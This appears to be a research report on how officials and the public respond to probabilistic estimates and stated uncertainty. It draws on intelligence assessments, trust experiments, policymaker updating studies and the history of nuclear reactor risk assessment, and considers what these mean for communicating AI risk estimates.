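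The raters were not intelligence analysts, and they graded reports rather than writing them, but anyone trying to follow the standards faces the same ambiguous wording. Several raters complained that the guide gave credit for including headings and caveats rather than for their quality. One noticed that a report could score "fair" for stating a probability with no explanation and score lower for explaining it badly, which gives a cautious analyst a reason to explain less.

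Another paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) is more positive, and says that the standards have steadily improved analytic rigour, based on scores that ODNI and agency evaluators gave using the same kind of guide. ODNI uses several raters for each report, so the scores may be reliable, but better scores do not show that the judgements became more accurate or that policymakers used them more. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that the agencies' norms came from respected insiders and that nobody has tested them systematically.

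### What officials do when they receive a number

The American scale lets analysts use words without numbers, and some agencies have required them to. In January 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, told its analysts that it did not condone percentages for likelihood. The usual reason is that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement, and so might push leaders to act on weak evidence.

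Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), tested how 407 national security officials at two American military colleges respond to stated probabilities. Most were officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence and other agencies. The researchers also tested 1,458 members of the public recruited online.

The participants read about proposals to rescue hostages, carry out a drone strike or help local forces fight insurgents. Some read the probabilities as words and others as matching percentages. In the middle version of the hostage case, for example, analysts thought it "likely", or 65 per cent likely, that the hostages were at the suspected site. Other versions gave higher or lower probabilities. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting for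 more information.

The numbers did not make anyone keener to act. Where they had an effect, they reduced support.

| Participants | Cases | Change in support when they saw numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All cases and versions | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| 208 officials | Middle hostage version | −0.92 |
| 199 officials | Middle hostage version | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All cases and versions | −0.45 |
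| 1,458 members of the public | Middle hostage version | −0.98 |

The 199 officials at the second college saw only the hostage case. Their average support for acting was 5.33 when they read probabilities in words and 4.52 when they read them in numbers, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

The evidence from officials is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Among the 208 officials who saw all three proposals, only one of the nine combinations of proposal and odds, in the hostage case, showed a statistically significant drop. One such result in nine could easily be luck, but the other group of officials saw the same case and shifted by almost the same amount, which makes luck less likely. So the caution looks real for the hostage case, and less certain for the drone strike and the aid to local forces,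 where only the public's answers changed clearly.

Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect. Seeing a number may remind readers that the plan could fail. A difference in meaning between the words and the numbers seems a less likely explanation. A review they cite puts the usual meaning of "likely" at 69 per cent, close to the 65 per cent that replaced it, and the public also backed the rescue less when they read "50 per cent" instead of "even chance", which is hard to misunderstand.

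The experiment changed the wording of the estimate without showing the method behind it. Its results therefore count against the fear that precision alone makes officials reckless, but it did not test whether officials would act more readily on an estimate if they could see how it was made.

### What officials do when they produce a number

In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked the 208 officials, and another online group, to estimate the chance that each of 35 statements about world affairs was true. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

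Officials who used percentages scored 14 per cent worse than those who used phrases, mainly because they gave more answers near 0 and 100. Without the worst-scoring quarter of officials, the gap shrank to 5 per cent, and among the better-scoring half it was not statistically significant.

The choice between words and numbers looks less important in a much larger dataset. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses 63,130 estimates from 1,894 officials at four Canadian, Norwegian, US and NATO colleges. When these officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true about 58 per cent of the time. Those who used phrases also did badly, and 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

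The average score was 0.280, so most of these officials would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question. They also leaned towards believing whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110 per cent.

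Before the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been, with a chart comparing the probabilities those groups gave with what happened. These officials had an average score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and nearly all the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. They would still have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time, and Friedman couldn't check whether the effect lasted.

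These were quick answers to a survey, and officials would presumably take more care over a real decision. The results still matter, because an official who sets a published estimate aside falls back on a prior view, as most of the policymakers at the Paris climate conference did, and the officials in this sample were far too certain of theirs. The two-minute lesson showed a track record, which is the one part of the method that the American directive does not ask analysts to show.

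### Three kinds of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser think agencies struggle to define confidence because the word covers three separate things: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable analysts disagree about the probability, and how much the estimate might change if analysts kept working on it. They call the last of these responsiveness.

Most people would call a forecast of war between the United States and China by 2030 low-confidence, because the evidence is thin and disagreement is wide. But another month of study would hardly change the forecast, so there is little point in waiting for a better one.

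In a 2016 experiment at the National War College, 223 officials considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and a proposal to restrict air travel after reports of a terrorist plot. Each official read one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart, and short statements about the reliability of the evidence, the amount of disagreement, and how much the estimate might change. A higher probability, less disagreement, and less prospect of the estimate changing each raised support for acting. More reliable evidence also seemed to raise support, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

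The officials also rated, from 1 to 7, whether decision makers should gather more information first.

| | Analysts say more work could change their view | Analysts say it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts largely agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials were clearly less keen to wait only when the analysts agreed and expected to learn nothing more. When the analysts disagreed, officials wanted more information even after reading that more work was unlikely to help. Experts usually disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and some of that disagreement may not narrow for years. Publishing the full range of their estimates could therefore encourage officials to wait for an answer that research cannot supply in time. This is the best experimental evidence in this report that openness delays decisions, though the cases were hypothetical and officials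 only said what they would prefer.

Confidence seems to have affected at least one real decision. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden was sure it belonged to a weapons programme, but he gave that judgement low confidence because he had found no other part of such a programme. By Hayden's account, Bush replied that the United States would not strike, because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat and low confidence made a strike hard to justify. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that the United States risked little by waiting, since analysts believed the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

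The National Intelligence University's paper on confidence levels gives "almost certainly" with "low confidence" as an example of a nonsensical combination. Hayden's briefing came close to combining them, and Bush apparently understood it.

### When acting is the precaution

In the 2017 scenarios, acting meant sending soldiers on a raid, firing a missile or backing a foreign force, and holding off was the cautious choice. For an AI regulator, the cautious choice is often to act, by requiring safety tests or limiting a training run, because holding off leaves the danger in place.

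The result could therefore apply to AI regulation in either direction. A stated probability of catastrophe should make officials readier to regulate if numbers make them warier of danger, but should make them wait if numbers make them warier of drastic action. The scenarios can't separate these explanations, because the dangerous option was always the active one. The finding applies more easily to a company deciding whether to release a model, because releasing it is both the active option and the risky one.

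In the 2016 study, the proposal to restrict air travel most resembles a regulator's choice, because acting meant taking a precaution. Officials gave it an average of 2.7 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the hostage rescue and 4.2 for the drone strike. This may reflect a reluctance to take costly precautions against uncertain threats, but the cases differed in many other ways. The main analysis also pools all three, so it does not show whether doubts about the evidence discouraged officials from restricting travel as much as from the rescue or the strike.

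The size of the probabilities also matters. The rescue in the 2017 study had chances of success between 50 and 80 per cent, and at those odds a number reminds the reader that the plan may fail. For rare disasters, a number could have the opposite effect. An official who reads "almost no chance" may not consider the risk any further, but one who reads 0.6 per cent can work out whether a precaution is worth its cost. Nobody in these studies faced that kind of choice.

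### The odds on bin Laden

In the spring of 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to order a raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living. Obama asked advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA team said 95 per cent and Morell said 60. Most of the others said about 80, and a few went as low as 30 or 40.

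Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) reports that Obama complained that the discussion of bin Laden's whereabouts gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the chances were about even. The economist John Kay disputes this account in *The Point Of Probabilities*. Kay thinks Obama's later remarks show that he did not mean to settle on 50 per cent. On Kay's reading, Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there.

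Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that advisers should have combined the odds for him. Suppose a president hears 40 per cent from one analyst and 80 per cent from another, and has no reason to trust either more. The situation is like drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which, where 40 per cent of the marbles are red in one and 80 per cent in the other. The chance of a red marble is

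½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.6, or 60 per cent.

So the range adds nothing to the 60 per cent figure when the president is choosing whether to act. They would give him a single figure and say how far it might move with more work. In an interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that by settling on 50 per cent, Obama had in effect given most weight to the least credible estimates.

The arithmetic is sound, but an average would not have told Obama why the estimates differed. When he asked, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted methods that had recently worked, while his own experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. And if Obama really was willing to order the raid at even odds, it made no difference whether the right figure was 60 or 95 per cent. Only an argument for a figure well below 50 could have mattered to the decision.

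Waiting was less useful by the spring of 2011 than it had been in the autumn of 2010. Obama had first sent the CIA back for more information. By spring the agency had run out of practical ways to get any, and each week raised the risk that the people in the compound would notice the surveillance or leave. Obama ordered the raid, and US forces found and killed bin Laden in May.

### A "low confidence" label in 2025

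On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and within hours President Donald Trump announced that they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The next day the DIA issued an early assessment that the strikes had set the programme back only a few months, people familiar with it told the Associated Press (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). The assessment soon leaked, and journalists learned that the DIA had given its judgement with low confidence.

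The administration made the low-confidence label central to its reply, and the White House put it in the headline of *CNN Spews Fake News Based on Leaked Low-Confidence Intel* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the report preliminary and low-confidence. According to OPB (2025), he also said that it indicated "moderate to severe" damage at the Fordo site, then added that severe was far more likely. Dieckmann and colleagues found this kind of selective reading of a range in their experiments. Good Morning America (2025) reports another criticism, that the assessment rested on a "linchpin assumption" and that if this was wrong, everything else was too.

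Analysts who state a linchpin assumption are following Directive 203. The low confidence was also ordinary. Agencies commonly attach that label to first assessments (Fox News, 2025), and a senior DIA official said that nobody had yet been able to inspect the sites (The Independent, 2025). The label meant that the evidence was thin and the damage could be greater or less than the DIA thought. It did not support Trump's claim that the programme was destroyed, which he had made before any formal assessment existed.

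So critics did use the analysts' own caveats against them, as the delay view predicts. But the caveats probably weren't decisive. The president had already committed himself in public, and Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* records that Hegseth also cited CIA, Israeli and international reports of severe damage. A report without the label would have met the same opposition and, like the 2002 estimate on Iraq, would have expressed more certainty than its evidence supported.

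The low-confidence label did less harm to the report's original purpose. According to Task & Purpose's *Leaked intel on Iran's nuclear facilities came from report*, the report was a "restrike report", which helps the military decide whether to hit a target again. A commander who is told, with low confidence, that the best-protected sites are still standing has good reason to check again before deciding, and the DIA official said the agency would keep refining the assessment as more intelligence came in.

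## Does admitting uncertainty cost an estimate its readers' trust?

The White House dismissed the DIA's report on Iran by pointing to its "low confidence" label. Scientists and officials often fear that readers will likewise take a range or a caveat as a sign of incompetence. Osman and colleagues have argued that more openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good". But in a 2019 survey of 1,253 American adults, reported in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 68 per cent said that whether scientists share their data and methods matters when deciding whether to believe a finding.

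People may not behave as they tell pollsters they do, so researchers have turned to experiments. These measure three outcomes that writers often treat as one: trust in the number, trust in the people who produced it, and willingness to act on it. A reader who sees a wide range should rely less on the exact figure, but has no obvious reason to trust the statisticians less for being honest about the uncertainty.

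### Ranges and vague caveats

Much of the evidence comes from a group at Cambridge. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

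Everyone then rated their trust in the number from 1 to 7. The average was 4.52 for the bare estimate and 4.31 with the range, a difference that could be due to chance. With the vague caveat, the average was 3.51.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison early in the Covid-19 pandemic, with 10,519 people in twelve countries and then with 2,309 in Britain, and reported the results in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. The table gives the difference in average trust, in standard deviations, from readers who saw only the number. On the seven-point scale, 0.15 standard deviations is about a fifth of a point and 0.55 is about three-quarters of a point.

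| | Number, with range | Number, with vague caveat | Source, with range | Source, with vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four British experiments, pooled | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.21 |
| Twelve countries, Covid hospital rate | −0.11 | −0.19 | No clear change | −0.09 |
| Britain, Covid deaths | +0.07 (could be chance) | −0.25 | No clear change | No clear change |

Giving a range slightly reduces trust in the number and barely affects trust in the source, while a vague caveat reduces trust more. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough to keep the admission of uncertainty from looking like incompetence. Readers told only that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" don't know how large the error could be and may assume it is large. Across the four experiments, the caveat made the number seem about twice as uncertain as the range did.

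Small differences in format also affected trust. In the third experiment, an article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Trust stayed about the same when the article added "range between 17,000 and 215,000", but dropped by about half a point when it gave the same range as "±99,000" or without the central figure. The "±" format did not clearly reduce trust in the next experiment, on migration, so its effect may not be general. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers did not take it as a sign of uncertainty.

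Migration is divisive in Britain, and people who disliked immigration trusted the migration figures less, but they did not react more strongly than others to the range. This is compatible with the selective reading that Dieckmann and colleagues found, since a reader can trust the whole range and still favour the end that suits them.

On 15 October 2019 the researchers tested this on visitors to the BBC News site. Each saw an article that gave the unemployment rate as "3.9%", as "an estimated 3.9%", or as that estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The researchers analysed responses from 1,531 readers who clicked through to a survey. Those who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as the other readers did.

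The BBC test is useful because it took place outside a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The readers volunteered, about three-quarters had a degree, and their trust in the statisticians was already high, at more than 5 out of 7. The uncertainty range they saw was also narrow. The test might well have missed a loss of trust as small as the 0.15 standard deviations found in the pooled experiments.

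No format in any of these experiments clearly raised trust, which is evidence against the idea that an agency can earn credibility just by publishing its error margins. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. A 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes earlier American studies by Johnson and Slovic on ranges for environmental health risks. In one of them, equal numbers of people agreed and disagreed that the range was a sign of honesty, and about a third thought it made the government seem less competent.

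Most of these numbers described the past or present, whereas an AI risk estimate is about the future. The second Covid study comes closest to testing whether that difference matters. Some readers saw the current average of 555 deaths a day in Britain, and others saw a forecast of 591 a day for the coming week. The forecast's range was 371 to 1,081. Readers thought the forecast more uncertain than the current figure even when nobody had mentioned uncertainty, but giving a range reduced trust in the forecast no more than it reduced trust in the current figure. Perhaps people expect forecasts to be uncertain and don't blame the forecaster for saying so. However, this forecast covered only the next week, so readers could soon check it.

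### When the projection changes

In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. People who read a forecast of Covid deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists than people who read a single number. Kerr and colleagues cite this result as an exception to their own.

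The Cambridge researchers asked about trust in the people who had produced one number, while Kreps and Kriner asked about trust in scientists in general, in a country where Covid policy was already partisan. Giving a range might not reduce trust in an unnamed statistician but still give people who doubt "the science" another reason to doubt it.

Kreps and Kriner also asked what happens when communicators leave out the uncertainty. Messages that stressed the most alarming projections initially raised support for using the models in policy by 21 per cent, mostly among people who knew less about science, according to Cornell University's account, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). But epidemic projections change as data arrive, and one of the surveys, described by Medical News Today, tested how people respond to reversals. Reversals could shrink the early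 gain or even leave people trusting science less.

Giving a range may lose some support immediately, while a falsely confident figure loses support later if it turns out to be wrong. Someone who needs a single vote next week might gain by hiding the range, but an agency that must publish a new estimate every year probably would not. There is less evidence for the later loss because these were one-off surveys that did not follow people through months of revisions. Kriner told PsyPost (2020) that it would be interesting to repeat the work after people had lived with the pandemic for longer. Kreps advised scientists to present models as simplifications and best estimates.

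Who criticises a model also matters. Attacks by Republican politicians, which people expected, did not change confidence in the models. But when people saw a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaging the models, support for using them to guide reopening fell by 13 per cent, and support for science fell too. His criticism seems to have been persuasive because it was surprising.

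### Trusting a text without agreeing with it

None of the Cambridge experiments on ranges required people to do anything with the numbers. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) came closer by comparing whole texts. One version came from official material written to persuade. The researchers rewrote the text for the other version to give benefits and drawbacks, state the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings.

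In April 2021, researchers gave unvaccinated British adults either a balanced or a persuasive text about Covid vaccines. Readers trusted the two texts about equally and were about as likely to say they would get vaccinated. The researchers then gave 1,034 people a balanced or persuasive text about building a new nuclear power station. Readers trusted the balanced version slightly more, at 4.92 out of 7 against 4.70, and thought better of its writer, but readers of the persuasive version were more in favour of building the plant.

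Trust and willingness to act moved in opposite directions. An agency that wants the plant could reasonably call this a disadvantage of openness. But the persuasive text left out drawbacks, and its readers might have supported the plant less if they had known about them. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support beforehand, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised it or the balanced one lowered it.

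In both studies, the balanced text gained the most trust among people who started out neutral or hostile towards vaccines. It made little difference among those who already favoured vaccines, and the most favourable, about a seventh of the sample, trusted the persuasive version slightly more. Balance therefore has more to offer an author writing for sceptics than one writing for allies. The effects were small, and because the researchers changed everything at once, we can't tell which part of the balanced text produced them.

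### How officials use study results

Officials read evidence as part of their job, so they might handle ranges better than the public. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested this at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth of the 400 respondents were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers, or staff of aid agencies and development banks.

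Their yardstick was the standard rule for combining a belief with new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

*k* = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study)

Variance measures how spread out the possible values are. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 4. If the belief and the study have equal variance, the official should move halfway to the study's finding, to 3 (*k* = ½). If the study's variance is three times the belief's, the official should move only a quarter of the way, to 2.5 (*k* = ¼).

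Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of cash payments to families, or of school meals, on enrolment. They then saw two invented study results and gave their probabilities again. The researchers randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the person had expected, and whether they came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none.

Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were surer of them, although they knew less about the programmes. All the groups gave good news more weight than bad. In the broader of two main samples, this weight, *k*, was 0.17 higher for good news. In the narrower sample, which included only answers with *k* between 0 and 1, the gap was 0.08 and could be chance. Respondents also neglected variance, discounting imprecise results less than the rule requires. This finding is less certain because it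 was statistically significant only in the narrower sample. The groups did not differ clearly in either bias, but the sample had so few policymakers that it could easily have missed a difference.

Vivalt and Coville calculate that these biases would accumulate over several studies. After six typical studies, a respondent would estimate that the programme raises enrolment by 4.5 points, when the correct figure is 4.1. The respondent's 95 per cent range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

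Vivalt and Coville also tested whether fuller statistics help, using a warm-up question about temperature. Some respondents saw only point estimates, some also saw confidence intervals, some saw the interquartile range (the middle half of the values) as well, and the rest saw all of these plus the highest and lowest values. Adding the confidence interval alone hardly changed how far people moved towards the new figures. Adding the interquartile range moved them further, much as showing every climate model moved some of the policymakers in Paris. Vivalt and Coville suggest fuller statistics for an audience that would otherwise ignore the findings, particularly bad news, but they don't claim that moving further is always better.

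Part of the problem may be that people don't understand confidence intervals. In a follow-up, 877 online workers had tokens to spend on studies of varying precision. The table compares the average price they would pay with the price the standard rule implies.

| How the study's precision appeared | Most precise study | Least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| Price under the standard rule | 39.8 | 4.9 |
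| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

People paid nearly as much for a poor study as for a good one when they saw intervals, and were somewhat better at telling the two apart when they saw sample sizes. They also paid more for a 99 per cent interval than for the 95 per cent interval from the same study, although both contain the same information.

The most telling result in the dispute over delay comes from Vivalt and Coville, who asked 308 people to divide a small real fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research. They promised to carry out one person's choice, picked at random. People saw real study results before choosing. When the estimated effects of cash transfers were a point higher, respondents gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the fund. When the confidence intervals were wide, respondents gave cash transfers 8.4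 points less and research 5.7 points more.

So respondents penalised variance when they spent money, even though they had neglected it when revising their beliefs. Choosing more research is sensible when the evidence is imprecise and waiting does little harm. Like the national security officials who preferred to wait when analysts disagreed, these respondents treated admitted uncertainty as a reason to put off some of the commitment.

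Other studies suggest that officials respond to evidence, but not to every part of the method. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2019) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, changed their beliefs in response, and put more value on larger studies. In a second experiment, the team gave mayors research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, along with templates to copy, which made their municipalities more likely to adopt the policy. This is one of the few experiments to measure a real policy change, but it can't separate the effect of the evidence from the convenience of a ready-made letter.

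Nakajima (2021) asked American education officials to choose between studies. The officials preferred large studies and ones from places like their own, but had no preference between randomised experiments and observational studies, though most researchers would think that difference important. Officials may look for signs of quality they can judge quickly, such as size and familiarity, and overlook the design.

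### What carries over to AI

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, readers with such weak prior beliefs should change their views a lot when they see a forecast.

In a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely changed their support for retraining or a universal basic income. ScienceBlog, however, reports that the 2060 date caused more worry about jobs than the nearer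 ones, and presents this as a credibility problem.

If people didn't believe the early dates, the rule explains why they did not update. A forecast that seems baseless has, in effect, a very large variance, so *k* is close to zero however little the reader knew before. Showing the method might then help by persuading readers that the forecast has some basis. Menon and Zhang did not test this, because they varied the date rather than how much of the method they showed. Readers may also find early dates easier to believe now than they did in 2024.

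Width alone need not make readers distrust AI risk estimates. The unemployment range that left trust intact ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of more than twelve, while the forecasts of catastrophe by 2050 on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard span a factor of five. On this evidence, an author should give a central figure with its range rather than writing only that the risk is "highly uncertain", which reduces trust more and tells the reader less.

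Kerr and colleagues cite studies in which readers trusted a claim less when a label said it rested on low-quality research than when it had no label. An honest label on most estimates of AI catastrophe would have to say something similar. The readers' reaction is sensible, but an author who adds such a label will be trusted less than a rival who leaves it off.

The BBC's readers were also judging government statisticians whom they already trusted, whereas AI risk estimates come largely from companies that sell AI, from campaigners and from researchers whom one side or the other suspects of an agenda. The balanced texts did best with doubters, which is encouraging, but the researchers who tested them had removed any named source. People who know a figure comes from an AI company may dismiss it without judging the text. If the Cuomo result holds for AI, a high estimate would also lose more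 trust when a well-known safety researcher criticises it than when an industry lobbyist does.

The kind of harm may matter more to the public than how the author presents the uncertainty. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Readers could therefore trust an estimate of extinction risk without many of them acting on it.

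Officials' preference for good news could work against a high estimate. If they treat AI risk as they treated school enrolment, they will accept a reassuring figure more readily than an alarming one. An official who already wants to regulate might do the reverse, because an alarming figure would support that position.

Officials' preference for large samples is also hard to satisfy, because forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes to report. They could report the number of forecasters instead, but that number means little if they all rely on the same few studies.

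## How did engineers come to act on probabilistic risk estimates?

Nuclear engineers in the early 1970s, like people who forecast AI catastrophes, wanted the probability of an accident that had never happened. No commercial reactor of the common light-water type had melted its core. The engineers used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps, estimates the chance of each step and combines them. Many of the steps, such as a pump failing to start, happen often enough to leave records. American regulators now rely on the method routinely, but they took about thirty years to do so. NASA tried it in the 1960s, dropped it, and took it up again after losing a Space Shuttle.

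### A small event tree

An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a cooling-water leak in a reactor, and traces every sequence of events that could follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leak happens about once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. An emergency pump should then start, but 1 time in 100 it doesn't. If the pump fails, operators can connect a backup supply, but 1 time in 20 they fail to do so.

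| After the leak | Calculation | Times per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump starts | 0.02 × 0.99 | 0.0198 | Core safe |
| Pump fails, backup works | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.00019 | Core safe |
| Pump and backup both fail | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.00001 | Core damaged |

The last line comes to one damaged core in 100,000 years of operation. Nobody could measure that directly, but engineers can test pumps and count how often operators make mistakes. Where they have no record for a part, they can use a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works back to its causes. If a pump fails whenever its motor, power supply or valve fails, and the chances of those failures are 0.004, 0.003 and 0.003, the pump's chance of failing is about 0.01.

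The multiplication assumes that the pump and the backup fail independently. If one leak in a thousand also floods the room that houses both, this adds 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002 a year, and the total triples to about 3 in 100,000. An analyst who overlooked the flood would publish a figure three times too low even though every number in the table was right.

In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent of one another. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The first full risk assessment of a nuclear reactor was a few months from completion at the time.

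### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Its officials wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975. The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser who met Rasmussen in March 1972, liked the plan but wondered whether the AEC dared to carry it out.

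The work took three years and millions of dollars. In November 1974 the AEC's own regulatory staff sent Rasmussen comments on a draft. The comments, published as the Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), included suggestions for explaining and justifying the methods better. The NRC published the final version, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), in October 1975. It is usually known by its report number, WASH-1400.

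In its press release, the NRC estimated that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of being killed by a reactor accident. It also said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The study's Executive Summary made similar comparisons, but counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer.

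Critics sent more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft, and the argument continued after publication. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, accused Rasmussen's team of suppressing a section on quality assurance, the checks that a plant is built as designed. In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In response, the NRC appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics of the study, past defenders, and people with no previous involvement.

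### What the Lewis committee found

In September 1978 the committee published its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). It judged the method of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more. The committee could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had made some cautious assumptions and given little weight to operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which pushed the estimates up. It had also treated common-cause failures inadequately, which probably pushed them down. But the committee was certain that the study's uncertainty ranges were much too narrow.

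Some of the errors were elementary. The team had two estimates of the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when it should, one a million times higher than the other, and took their geometric mean, which is a thousand times lower than the higher estimate. The committee thought the lower estimate was irrelevant.

At Browns Ferry, the last four pressure-relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because they had run out of the compressed air that moved them. The team treated this as a random failure and calculated a 63 per cent chance that it would have happened sooner, when it would have been more dangerous. The committee remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15 per cent chance of going 500 on the next.

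The study also stated that strontium leaking through groundwater into a small river would stay well below the permitted level. When the committee redid the calculation with the study's own figures, the result was ten times the limit.

Outsiders could find these mistakes because the team had published its working, but finding them was hard. WASH-1400 was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Lewis and colleagues describe being sent from the main report to one appendix and then another without ever reaching the final word on a subject. The committee called the difficulty of following the report a major failing because it had crippled many attempts at a serious review. Publishing a method therefore does not always make it practical for readers to check.

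The committee also found evidence for the view that openness invites obstruction. It complained that in reactor safety a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Useful comments were hard to find among the rest, and some NRC staff had become so defensive that they held on to calculations they should have given up.

Leaving out the section on quality assurance is the clearest case of someone acting on the fear of opponents. E. Gilbert, a member of the study team, told the committee that the pages ought to raise public confidence in government inspectors. But Gilbert thought the project's leaders had been right to omit them, because opponents could have used them to "support the worst fears and insecurities of the professional intervenors". The study team said that the pages were not relevant to its task. The committee rejected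 the charge of dishonesty, though one member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from that part of the report. The omission did not protect the study, because critics could now allege a cover-up. That was probably worse publicity than a list of construction faults that inspectors had found and corrected.

### The withdrawal and the accident

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress the agency's response, which was narrower than many people remember. In the enclosed statement (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. But it kept the rest of the study for use where the data were good enough, and supported wider use of the method in regulation.

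The NRC also let its staff use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences, as long as they took the committee's criticisms into account. Staff could not make the probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision, and they had to send the committee's report with every copy of the study.

The public heard a simpler account a few days later, when The MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast *Nuclear Reactors*. The television programme opened by telling viewers that opponents of nuclear energy had received a psychological boost because the government had admitted that some of its reassurance was unfounded.

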